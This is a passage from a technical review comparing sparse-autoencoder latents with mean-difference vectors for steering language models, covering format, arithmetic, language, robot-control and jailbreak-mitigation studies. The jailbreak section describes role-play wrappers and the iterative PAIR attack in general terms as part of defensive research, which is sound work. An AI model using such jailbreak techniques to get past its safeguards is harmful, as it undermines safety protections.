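Here π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a reference share, set to 0.001 for every tag, which penalizes false positives heavily. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", so that π is 0.01 and k is about 10. A latent that detects 80 of them, with 20 false positives, has an ordinary F1 of 0.80 but a calibrated F1 of 0.42. A stricter latent that detects only 50, with one false positive, has a lower ordinary F1 (0.66) but a higher calibrated F1 (0.62).

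Jørgensen and Hansen suspect this works because users tag the main topic of a post and leave out side topics. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without being tagged "Europe". A strict score favours a high threshold, which counts a topic only when the latent is active through much of the post.

They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, drop latents with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 pairs of latent and tag with the highest calibrated F1. Dropping the rare tags probably helps the latents in more than one way. It makes the scores less noisy, but popular topics are also more likely to have a latent of their own, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out.

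For steering, they clamp the latent at every token of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, at layer 17 or layer 32. They test 20 values between 100 and 575 on 20 instructions per pair, repeatedly choosing the best value on 15 instructions and scoring it on the other five. Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept in AxBench, but they used five instructions, and using 15 makes an unlucky choice less likely. The re-test instead describes its procedure as a departure from AxBench on the grounds that AxBench used one strength for all latents.

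On several forums, the selected latents scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA reference (0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31 of the same model). They still scored lower than prompting. As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random latents, with their existing Neuronpedia descriptions, through their own evaluation. They describe the results as largely consistent with AxBench's, so their version of the test doesn't seem to have inflated the scores by itself, whereas the change in scoring probably did for Arad and colleagues.

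Overfitting is also unlikely to explain the result. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted π₀ and the minimum number of posts by hand to improve the concept ratings, but only at layer 32 and on seven of the forums. The method also worked at layer 17, which they had kept out of the tuning.

In one successful example from Jørgensen and Hansen, a model steered with an alcohol latent was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5. When the model was steered with a China latent and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it gave a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it ignored the question. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents controlled damage to the model, and consider it more useful for confirming what a latent means than for products.

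The judge also made errors that lowered some scores. Steering with a latent labelled "training" made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. In a trial with Danish students, the students tended to give some higher ratings than the judge did, but the trial was too small to show whether the judge favours particular methods.

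### Sparsity, output score and selection

Jørgensen and Hansen used very sparse autoencoders, with about 10 active latents per token, while the descriptions on Neuronpedia belong to denser ones. Steering worked about as well when they repeated the experiment with denser autoencoders. They contrast this with the result of Wang and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues tested whether interpretability predicts steering across whole dictionaries, which is a different question. A dense dictionary whose latents are poor on average may still contain 50 excellent ones.

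Leaving out the output score reduced performance only modestly. This is consistent with the earlier test, where a threshold of 0.001 raised the score at layer 31 only from 0.387 to 0.415. Matching latents to human tags found ones that steer, even without testing their effect on the output. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that the inputs that activate a latent have little predictive value for steering. The results may differ because the Stack Exchange method uses a latent's activation over a whole post, while the input score uses only the token where the activation peaks. A latent that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball may represent the topic, whereas one that peaks on the word "baseball" may represent only the word.

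Jørgensen and Hansen also gave their selected latents the old Neuronpedia descriptions, to separate the choice of latents from the choice of labels. These latents still steered better than random latents with descriptions from the same source, so better selection helps even when the labels don't improve.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B with its public sparse autoencoders, but did not manage to steer the model well.

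### Whether the rebuttal covers the mean difference

The 50 best pairs come from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. The result shows that the decoder directions of some latents steer well and that labelled data can be used to find them. But a person who wants to steer usually starts with a concept, and the experiment does not measure how often the dictionary has a good latent for a given concept. AxBench also took its concepts from latents, but it sampled them without first checking which ones matched best.

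Arguably, the concepts used to test steering should come from the dictionary itself. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) objects that AxBench assumes a fixed list of concepts, although unsupervised methods discover different ones. A test on a fixed list measures both how complete a dictionary is and how well its directions steer. Both matter to someone who needs a model to talk about a given topic, such as baseball, but someone who wants to understand the model may care only about the directions.

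The tags are also easier concepts than the original descriptions. "Baseball" is simpler to work into an answer than "specific identifiers or entries in a structured data format", and prompting also did better with the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels cannot explain everything, because the latents nearly matched prompting on the concept rating, which they had not done with Neuronpedia's labels. But that rating cannot exceed 2, so if prompting was already close to the maximum, easier labels alone would have narrowed the gap.

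The main weakness of the re-test is that it used AxBench's score for the mean difference, which was measured on other concepts and layers. The mean difference might have improved as much as the latents did if it had been tested on the tags. That test would take little work, since posts with a given tag could serve as positive examples and other posts as negative ones.

AxBench compared mean-difference directions with sparse autoencoder latents chosen by AUROC, using the same concepts for both. The mean-difference directions steered better, though at layer 31 of the 9B model they led only by 0.158 to 0.143. But AUROC measures how well a latent detects a concept, not how well it steers the model.

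Liu, Wang and Zou also tested both approaches on the same three tasks, but used large sets of latents instead of single ones. The tasks were handling conflicts between a given text and the model's knowledge, changing sentiment, and reducing toxic language. The table shows success rates in per cent, with ranges over the four ways of ranking latents.

| Model and task | Unsteered | Mean difference | Selected latents | With neighbours |
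|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.5–70.0 | 68.6–71.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 45.1–65.6 | 47.3–66.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 72.3–80.8 | 74.5–85.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.5–59.8 | 59.5–60.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.4–50.0 | 46.4–50.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 71.3–73.8 | 73.3–75.5 |

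The selected latents did better in five of the six rows, by a wide margin on Llama and usually a small one on Gemma. On Llama, the higher success rates came with somewhat lower fluency, so part of the gain may come from stronger steering rather than a better direction. Still, this is the most direct evidence that selected latents can outperform the mean difference, at least when a method combines many of them.

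### Selection as supervision

Using labelled examples to choose a latent removes the advantage of training the dictionary without labels. The Stack Exchange method needs at least 50 tagged posts for each concept, which is close to the 72 positive examples that AxBench used to compute the mean difference. Anyone with those posts can compute a mean difference from them in seconds. Both methods are then supervised, and a fair comparison would give them the same examples.

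The two methods use the labels differently, though. A mean difference estimates every entry of the steering vector from the examples, which is 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B. Choosing one of 131,000 latents requires only about as much information as 17 yes-or-no answers (2¹⁷ = 131,072). The rest of the information in the latent's vector comes from the unlabelled text used to train the dictionary. With only a few examples, the restricted choice should be an advantage because it is less likely to fit noise. With many examples, the mean difference should catch up, and it can represent concepts that have no latent in the dictionary.

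The available results are consistent with this expectation but don't test it properly. Latents did better in Anthropic's informal comparison, which used only one or two positive and negative texts per concept. The mean difference did better in AxBench, which used 72 of each. A proper test would vary the number of examples while keeping the concepts, layers and judge fixed.

The output score uses no labels for the concept, so filtering by it preserves more of the original advantage. But it requires testing the model's output for each candidate, and the mean difference was not tested this way in these comparisons. One could compute several mean differences, from different layers or tokens, and keep the one that most raises the probability of words related to the concept. Ye and colleagues got large gains by changing which activations they recorded, which suggests that this kind of selection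 could also help the mean difference.

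## Tests on particular behaviours

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compared steering with latents to steering with the mean difference, using the same or similar examples for both. In most of the tasks, such as producing valid JSON, solving arithmetic problems or getting a robot to open a drawer, success is easier to check than the presence of a concept. Single latents had mixed results on these tasks, while combinations of latents usually did better than the mean difference.

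### Output formats

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Jiaqing Xie compared single latents with the mean difference on prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Xie computed the mean difference from pairs of prompts that were the same except that one included an instruction such as "use only lowercase letters". To choose a latent, Xie listed the most active latents at the last token of each version and kept those listed only for the version with the instruction. This removed latents for API requests and technical documentation, which ranked near the top with or without an instruction and did not help when Xie steered with them.

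Xie steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B at layer 31 with a constant strength. Each format had between 409 and 454 prompts. Xie used half of them to build the directions and a fifth, without the instruction, to test them. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed the check. The prompting column gives the results for the unsteered model with the word "JSON" added to the prompt or, for the other two formats, the full instruction.

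| Format | Prompting | Mean difference | Best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 67.07 | 97.56 | 43.90 |
| Lowercase | 80.00 | 95.56 | 92.22 |
| Uppercase | 70.11 | 65.52 | 81.61 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 82 prompts for JSON, 90 for lowercase and 87 for uppercase. On lowercase, the mean difference passed 86 times and the latent 83 times, a negligible difference. On uppercase, the latent passed 71 times and the mean difference 57 times. That gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is still a single result on 87 prompts. Only the JSON gap, 80 passes against 36, is so large that the small test set doesn't matter.

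Three latents passed the selection for JSON, and Xie thought all their descriptions seemed relevant. They scored 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%. The two lowercase latents scored over 90%, although their descriptions mention audio production and punctuation in conversations. The uppercase latent's description mentions rules in user agreements. Descriptions were therefore a poor guide to steering here too. Each JSON latent may have covered only part of what the format requires, and Xie suggests combining them. Steering strength could also have contributed to the low JSON scores, since Xie reports one strength for all latents on these tasks.

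When the mean difference steered the model towards JSON, every answer began with "fastjson", the name of a software library. That opening accounted for some of the method's success, but not all of it, because adding the word to the prompt worked less well than steering.

Two other IFEval tasks were less informative. Xie found that latents and the mean difference did about equally well at making the model answer in each of ten languages, but there were only about 19 test prompts per language. For instructions to include a particular word, the most active latents were nearly the same with and without the instruction, so the method yielded no latents to steer with. This is probably because the required word changes from prompt to prompt, so the prompts share no single concept.

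The format checks also don't test the content of an answer. An irrelevant reply passes if it is in lowercase, for example, so these scores measure how strongly steering changes the format but miss most of the harm it does to answer quality.

### Arithmetic and decaying strength

For arithmetic, Xie steered the base versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 20 and Gemma 2 9B at layer 31. Xie contrasted a word problem preceded by eight worked examples with the same problem alone, to make the model reason step by step without seeing the examples. The table shows the percentage of outputs whose last number was the correct answer. GSM8K is the hardest of the four problem sets.

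| Model and problems | Unsteered | Mean difference | "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | One latent | "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 12.1 | 15.1 | 16.8 | 16.4 | 27.2 |
| 2B, ASDiv | 49.0 | 46.1 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 60.9 |
| 2B, MAWPS | 56.3 | 54.2 | 54.8 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 79.6 |
| 2B, SVAMP | 39.6 | 40.3 | 38.9 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 48.3 |
| 9B, GSM8K | 22.3 | 53.4 | 53.9 | 49.1 | 48.7 | 69.6 |
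| 9B, ASDiv | 72.7 | 70.5 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 82.3 |
| 9B, MAWPS | 80.2 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 82.1 | 81.6 | 94.7 |
| 9B, SVAMP | 64.7 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 68.6 | 67.5 | 80.6 |

The latent beat the mean difference in seven of the eight rows and lost only on GSM8K with the larger model. It also wins in the same seven rows if a correct number anywhere in the output counts as a correct answer.

The columns with single words suggest why. On the 2B model, the mean difference tended to make answers start with "If", so Xie also tested the unsteered model with "If" added to the prompt. The matching word for the latent was "Since". On the 9B model, the words were "First" and "to". The latent always scored within 1.1 points of its word alone. The mean difference scored within 1.5 points of its word in six rows and within 3 points in the other two. The comparison is therefore mostly between opening words. "Since"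 leads the 2B model to the right answer more often than "If" does, but that is little evidence about which direction better represents reasoning.

This is what one would expect from the way Xie steered. A constant strength of 600 made the 2B model write "Since Since Since", and 200 was less destructive but still worked poorly. Xie therefore let the strength fall with each generated token:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

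Here t counts the generated tokens from zero, ω sets the rate of decay and k its steepness. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 for the first token, 119 for the second, 50 for the third and 3.2 for the ninth. Xie also rescales each edited activation to its original length. The vector can thus determine how the answer starts, and the model then continues with almost no steering.

The latent needed the schedule to succeed, and the schedule may have favoured it in the comparison. Xie introduces the schedule to fix problems with constant steering using latents, and does not make clear whether it was also applied to the mean difference. For the 9B model, the main comparison uses the latent's best score on each benchmark, which came from k = 3 on GSM8K and k = 4 on SVAMP. Xie also passed over the most active candidate latent for this model because another one worked better. An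 experimenter using a mean difference has no such choice without computing several.

Test set size explains much less here than it does for formats. The test sets contain between 1,000 and 2,306 problems, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of roughly 1 to 2 points. The 1.9-point gap on SVAMP with the 2B model could be chance, but the 14.1-point gap with the 9B model is too large to be. The SVAMP percentages are possible only if the test used all 1,000 problems, although Xie describes reserving half of the data for training. Some test problems may therefore have been used to build both directions.

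Xie ran each experiment once. Repeating the same runs would have changed little, because there was almost no randomness in how the model chose its words. It would be more useful to repeat them with eight different worked examples, which might make either direction produce a different opening word and change the ranking.

Steering can also make the model fail at problems it could already solve. The mean difference more than doubled the 9B model's accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it by 10 points on SVAMP, where problems are shorter and simpler. The latent did not lower accuracy on any set. Neither method came close to the accuracy achieved with eight worked examples.

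### Choice of language

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, tested language choice on a larger scale. They asked the base versions of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming the language, so steering had to determine it. The tests covered twelve target languages and three collections of sentences. For each language and collection, they used 100 sentences to build the directions and 100 to test them. They chose the layer and strength using another 20 sentences in each of four languages.

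Wong and colleagues look for latents that are active in at least 80% of sentences in the target language. Most of these respond to punctuation, spaces and other general features of text. To remove them, they run the model on random sequences of tokens and discard every latent that is active there just as consistently. Usually fewer than five latents per language remain. The steering vector is the sum of their decoder directions, weighted by average activation. The tuned setting used only the top latent in three of the nine combinations of model and collection, the top two in two, and all that remained in four. On Llama, the top latent alone did nearly as well as the full set.

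The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by the BLEU of those outputs, which measures overlap with a reference translation. A model that writes fluent nonsense in Spanish therefore scores low. The table shows averages over languages and collections.

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Language named in the prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |
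| LangFIR | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Mean difference | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Mean difference over all latents | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| PCA | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

The chosen latents and the mean difference performed similarly on all three models. On Gemma 3 1B, both worked best at layer 17. On Gemma 3 4B, the latents worked best at layer 19 and the mean difference at layer 23. On Llama, both worked best at layer 18 on two of the collections, but on the third the latents worked best at layer 12 and the mean difference at layer 21.

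The scores vary widely between languages. On Llama, the latents beat the mean difference in nine of twelve languages, including Indonesian by 24.1 to 15.6 and Polish by 16.1 to 6.9. But they scored only 4.5 in Vietnamese and 2.7 in Dutch, where the mean difference scored 19.7 and 23.7. Without those two languages, the latents would have averaged 27.3 and the mean difference 22.3. Wong and colleagues suggest that the quality of the sparse autoencoder or the tuning on only four languages could explain the weak results. Either way, an unlucky choice of latent can remove almost the whole effect, whereas the mean difference never fell this far behind the latents on Llama.

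The mean difference used English sentences and their translations, while the latents needed only text in the target language and random tokens. Performance on Llama hardly changed with as few as ten sentences. For a language with little translated text, not needing translations could matter more than a one-point difference in score.

Wong and colleagues applied PCA only to activations from the target language, much as AxBench applied it only to positive examples, so their PCA baseline provides no evidence about contrastive pairs.

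In a second test, the models read an English passage and had to answer a question about it in another language. Averaged over models and five languages, the latents scored 19.4, the mean difference 18.9, PCA 12.6 and a prompt naming the language 10.8. The unsteered models scored 13.2, so the prompt did not help. Wong and colleagues found that the prompted models almost always answered in English, and they suspect the long English passage was the cause. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, so the result may not hold for chat models.

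Selectivity is another measure of side effects. When Wong and colleagues removed the two strongest latents for a language from Llama's activations, the model became worse at predicting text in that language but hardly changed in the others. English was an exception, as removing its latents had almost no effect on any language. Wong and colleagues did not run this test on the mean difference, so the experiment suggests that the latents are selective but does not show that they are more selective than the mean difference.

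### Refusal and jailbreaks

Two studies from 2024 had already tested latents on specific tasks. Aleksandar Makelov's *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* used indirect object identification, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Makelov reported that latents steered the model as well as features found using labels, though the task was very narrow. O'Brien and colleagues amplified latents that were active when a model refused unsafe requests. The model refused more often, but its general performance fell substantially, including on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem-solving.

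Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, addressed this problem using far more latents. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. Their method, CC-Delta, runs the model on the same request with and without the wrapper and compares the latents on the request's own words. A statistical test keeps latents that shift consistently in one direction across requests. The method then moves the most reliable ones back by their average shift, multiplied by a strength factor. Effective protection often took tens to hundreds of latents.

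The baseline added the mean difference in activations between whole prompts with and without the wrapper, at the same layer. Both methods used the same 2,020 prompt pairs, which covered five kinds of wrapper. When its latents and strength are fixed, CC-Delta also amounts to adding one vector to the activation, because decoding is linear apart from a constant. The test therefore compares two fixed vectors.

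Safety is one minus the average harmfulness of the answers, as rated by two automatic judges. An unintelligible answer counts as safe, so a high safety score can also result from damage to the model. Assogba and colleagues also measured fluency, MMLU accuracy and IFEval accuracy, and for each method reported the highest safety score at which none of these fell by more than a set number of points. The limit in the table is 10 points for twelve standard attacks and 25 for PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers.

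| Model and layer | Standard: unsteered | Latents | Mean difference | PAIR: unsteered | Latents | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 22.0 | 67.5 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 19.4 | 34.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 17 | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 17.3 | 66.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 19 | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 17.3 | 62.9 | 27.5 |

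The latents did better in every comparison at these limits, though only by 0.4 points for Gemma 2 9B against the standard attacks. Their advantage was larger on PAIR and other attacks that were not used to build the vectors. The mean difference worked better for Gemma 2 9B on the kinds of attack used for training.

Without a limit on damage, both methods reached safety scores above 97% on every model, which made the comparison meaningless. Steering Gemma 2 9B with latents, for example, gave 98.9% for safety and 0% for fluency. Instruction following usually declined first. IFEval accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the gain in safety, perhaps because many jailbreaks are themselves unusual instructions and a model that ignores them also ignores harmless ones. Steering with latents left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged over a wide range of strengths.

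Part of the latents' advantage may come from tuning. The experimenters could vary both the number of latents and their strength, but only the strength of the mean difference, so they had more chances to find a good setting for the latents within the limit. They also chose the layer by how well the latents worked there. On Llama, the mean difference had almost no effect at one strength and did severe damage at the next, so a finer search might have found a useful strength in between.

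But the choice of latents mattered. On Llama, comparing whole prompts instead of matching words made the trade-off worse, and so did dropping the statistical test. With both changes, the method was close to an ordinary mean difference over latents, and it lost fluency and knowledge as soon as safety rose. Using only the matching words for the mean difference did not help, because safety no longer improved with steering strength. Assogba and colleagues argue that earlier attempts used too few latents and relied too much on the latents' descriptions. The descriptions of their own best latents were little help, since the top one concerned free speech and the right of assembly, and another concerned musicians.

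Prompting is also competitive with steering here. A reminder to answer responsibly raised safety by 6 to 11 points on the standard attacks, with almost no loss of ability. On Llama, the reminder brought safety to 77.3%, compared with 74.1% for steering with latents within the 10-point limit. On the other three models, steering with latents within that limit gave higher safety than the reminder but reduced ability more.

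### Robot control

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. For each task, they recorded 15 attempts, separated the successes from the failures, and built steering edits from the activations. They then tested the edits on 30 new attempts. For two of the three simulated benchmarks, they used models from early in training, because fully trained ones failed too rarely to provide a contrast.

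The sparse autoencoder baseline combined the top-ranked latents, and the mean difference contrasted successes with failures. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the unsteered model's success rate, which ranged from about 32% to 71%.

| Benchmark and model | Latents | Mean difference | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| RoboCasa, GR00T N1.5 | 10 | 3 | 16 |
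| RoboCasa, Diffusion Policy | 10 | 4 | 13 |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 17 | 4 | 33 |
| LIBERO-10, π0-FAST | 15 | 10 | 23 |
| MetaWorld, π0.5 | 8 | 10 | 25 |
| MetaWorld, π0-FAST | 8 | 0 | 11 |

The latents gained more than the mean difference in six of the seven rows, but this may be because of how Miao and colleagues chose the strength. They describe a strict separation of training and test attempts, yet report the latents at the best of four strengths for each task. With 30 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, a measured rate has a standard error of about 9 points. If they used the test attempts to choose among four equally good strengths, the best would look about 9 points better than it really was. That is enough to explain the latents' lead in every row except LIBERO-10 with π0.5, where the lead was 13 points.

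The conceptor, the method Miao and colleagues propose, did best throughout. It multiplies the activation by a matrix instead of adding a vector. To build the matrix, they measure how much the activations vary in each direction during successful attempts. A direction with variance λ receives the weight λ/(λ + c), where c is a constant, so directions with large variance pass through and those with small variance shrink. They do the same for failures, then combine the two sets of weights to favour directions that are prominent only in successes. A direction with weights of 0.9 for success and 0.1 for failure keeps 82% of its size, while one with 0.9 for both keeps 10%. The edited activation is a mixture of the original and the filtered one.

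Miao and colleagues estimate that the conceptor matrix acts mainly on about 1% of the 1,024 dimensions in π0.5. They conclude that the difference between success and failure occupies several directions, which no single added vector can capture. Combining latents does not overcome this limit, because the sum of several decoder directions is still one vector. However, unlike either baseline, the conceptor has an effect that depends on the current activation, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of using several directions from the benefit of adapting the edit to the activation.

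### One latent or many

Single latents gave no consistent result. In Xie's tests, they did much worse than the mean difference on JSON, about the same on lowercase, and better on uppercase and most arithmetic. Sets of latents did better than the mean difference in most tests against jailbreaks and in robot control, and in five of the six comparisons by Liu, Wang and Zou. This is the best-supported pattern in the task tests, because the three research groups used different models, tasks and ways of choosing latents. In the jailbreak and robot studies, though, the experimenters may have tuned the latents more thoroughly than the mean difference.

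Language is the main behaviour for which one latent was often enough. A language affects almost every word of a text and is common in training data, so a dictionary is likely to learn a separate latent for it. Two studies also found a near tie between latents and the mean difference, although Xie's language tests were small. Protection from jailbreaks probably involves many concepts, such as harm, role-play and authority. The JSON result, the failure to find a latent for including a given word, and the robot results each come from one study.

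The results only partly fit the expectation that latents help most when examples are scarce. The robot experiments, which had 15 attempts per task, fit it, as does the JSON test, where the mean difference did better with about 200 pairs. But latents kept their advantage on jailbreaks even with 2,020 pairs. They may have helped there by ignoring changes specific to the training attacks. More pairs from the same five wrappers would only make those changes easier to learn.

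### Effect and damage

How a task is scored determines whether the score reflects damage from steering. Format checks do not detect it. On arithmetic problems and in robot control, a damaged model gives wrong answers or drops the object, so the score combines the intended effect with the damage and doesn't show how much of each there was. BLEU adds a check on translation quality. Only Assogba and colleagues compared the methods at similar levels of damage to other abilities, so the evidence that latents work better at equal damage comes mainly from one study of one behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues had found much greater damage when steering refusal with latents, so using latents does not by itself keep the damage low.

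Prompting often worked as well as steering or better. A prompt with eight worked examples beat steering on all the arithmetic sets, and a prompt naming the language beat it on translation. Steering beat the instruction for lowercase with either method, for uppercase with a latent, and for answering questions about an English passage in another language. In those cases the model often failed to follow a clear instruction, and editing the activations can help most when that happens.

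None of these studies tested PCA on contrastive pairs. In Ye and colleagues' tests, PCA steered better than the mean difference with ordinary negative examples, so the mean difference may not be the strongest contrastive direction to compare with latents on these tasks.

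## Experiments that express one kind of direction in terms of the other

In the task tests, combinations of latents usually steered better than the mean difference, possibly because a mean difference mixes useful latents with irrelevant ones, which a sparse autoencoder could separate. Attempts in 2024 to find these latents by passing the steering vector through the encoder and seeing which ones responded gave mixed results. Conmy and Nanda found both relevant and seemingly irrelevant latents in their GPT-2-XL vectors, and removing the latter sometimes improved steering. Another group found that vectors rebuilt from latents were much worse than the originals at making a model translate English into Spanish. Mayne and colleagues then showed that an encoder gives misleading results when its input is a steering vector.

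### A steering vector in the encoder

They computed a mean difference for corrigibility at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using 290 pairs of multiple-choice answers, and passed it through a Gemma Scope encoder with 16,384 latents. As a control, they passed in a vector of zeros, which contains no concept, and got almost the same results. The most active latent, number 4888, had a value of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zero vector, and four of the five most active latents were the same for both. Latents 4888 and 15603 also came first and second for the six other behaviours they tested, including sycophancy and refusal.

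The cause is the learned bias βᵢ in the encoder's formula, zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ·h + βᵢ). Training sets βᵢ to suit ordinary activations, which are much longer than a steering vector. When the input is a steering vector v, uᵢ·v is small, so βᵢ largely determines which latents are active.

Making the vector longer doesn't help. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along the encoder vector of latent 4888, whatever the text is about. The encoder adds a β of 86.2, which offsets this component, so the sum is usually close to zero. Subtracting one side of a contrastive pair from the other cancels the component, but the encoder still adds β. The corrigibility vector contributes only about 6 of the latent's value of 95. At ten times the length it would contribute about 60, and the latent's value would rise to about 149 instead of falling towards zero.

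### Negative components

A second problem would remain even if every β were zero. Latents cannot have negative values, but a difference between two activations can easily contain a negative amount of one.

Suppose latent 1 has the direction (1, 0) and latent 2 has the direction (−0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is −0.8. Let each latent's encoder vector equal its decoder vector. Examples without the concept have the activation (5, 0), and examples with it have (0, 0). Latent 1 is therefore 5 without the concept and 0 with it, while latent 2 is 0 in both cases. The mean difference is (−5, 0).

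If we pass the mean difference, (−5, 0), through the encoder, latent 1 gets −5, which ReLU replaces with 0, and latent 2 gets (−0.8) × (−5) = 4. The result leaves out latent 1, the only latent that changed, and includes latent 2, which was never active. Decoding it gives (−3.2, 2.4), which is 37 degrees away from the mean difference.

Mayne and colleagues found a real case of this. Latent 14004 was much more active on the answers that rejected correction, so the corrigibility vector should contain a negative amount of it, but the encoder gave it a value of zero. The encoder also gave a positive value to latent 3517, which was rarely active on either set of answers but has a cosine of −0.82 with latent 14004. Negative changes are common. Of the 100 latents that changed most between the two sets of answers, 44 to 58 decreased, depending on the behaviour.

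They also ask whether a steering vector has a single interpretation. In the example, adding (−5, 0) to the activation (5, 0) switches latent 1 off, but adding it to (0, 0) switches latent 2 on. The latents that a vector affects can therefore depend on the input text.

### Subtracting after encoding

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations on each side of the contrast, then subtracting the latent values. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. In the example, this gives −5 for latent 1 and 0 for latent 2, which decode to exactly (−5, 0). They left testing for later work and warned that each difference would include the errors of two reconstructions.

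Several later methods start from this latent-space mean difference. They encode the activations, average each latent over the positive and negative examples, and subtract to get Δzᵢ. Then they choose a set S of latents to keep and decode only those:

v = Σ Δzᵢdᵢ, with i in S

The methods differ mainly in how they choose S. The basic version keeps fixed numbers of the largest increases and the largest decreases, then scales the decoded vector to length 1. Morise (2026) calls this version SAE-CAA and uses it as a baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*.

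### What filtering removes

The decomposition of the mean difference into latents and reconstruction error shows what such a filter discards:

mean difference = Σ(in S) Δzᵢdᵢ + Σ(not in S) Δzᵢdᵢ + Δe

Decoding S alone drops both the second sum and Δe, the change in average reconstruction error. Dropping only Δe can make steering worse. In the language tests by Wong and colleagues, the mean difference over all latents nearly matched the ordinary mean difference on the two Gemma models but largely failed on Llama. The two vectors differed only by Δe if they came from the same sentences and layer. The few latents that passed the filter worked well on Llama even though they also omit Δe. One possible explanation is that Δe offsets something harmful in the other latents, so it can be dropped safely only along with them.

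The second sum contains many small changes. Suppose 1,000 latents each change by 0.1 because of accidental differences between the examples, and their directions are at right angles to each other. Together they add a component of length √1000 × 0.1, or about 3.2, which could be as large as the change in the main baseball latent. Removing them makes the direction more accurate. But if the dictionary splits the concept across many latents, the filter also removes small changes that belong to the concept.

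Filtering latents by how much they change doesn't remove a consistent difference in style. If all the baseball examples are more formal than the others, a latent for formality will change a lot and stay in S. Some methods therefore add other filters, such as the random-token test used for languages. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) keeps the ordinary mean difference but subtracts latents whose descriptions seem irrelevant and adds others whose descriptions fit the concept. Each of these three parts has its own scaling factor to tune. This method could remove formality if the descriptions are accurate, which earlier tests give reason to doubt.

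In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) filter latents in three steps. They first remove latents active on more than 1% of tokens, because these tend to dominate the difference without being specific to the task. They then remove latents that respond most strongly to the special token at the start of every text. Finally, they keep the n₁ latents with the largest increases and the n₂ with the largest decreases.

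In practice they set n₂ to zero because including decreases often made steering worse. This may be because some decreases reflect incidental topics in the negative examples. For conspiracy theories, the negative examples included a sentence about a forecast of rain, and one of the largest decreases was in a latent for weather, but a model doesn't have to avoid mentioning weather to talk about conspiracies. Encoding before subtracting makes negative components available, but this method works better without them, at least when the negative examples are a handful of unrelated sentences.

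### Amplifying latents before subtracting

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, choose latents by how reliably they separate the two sides. A latent's score is the absolute difference between its averages on the two sides, divided by the sum of its variances on them. They multiply the top k latents by a factor m, leave the others unchanged, decode, and add back the original reconstruction error. The steering vector is the difference between the two sides' averages of these edited activations. They call the method SDCV, for sparse autoencoder-denoised concept vectors.

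Despite the name, the method removes nothing. Editing an activation this way adds (m − 1)zᵢdᵢ for each chosen latent, so the new vector is:

v = mean difference + (m − 1) Σ(in S) Δzᵢdᵢ

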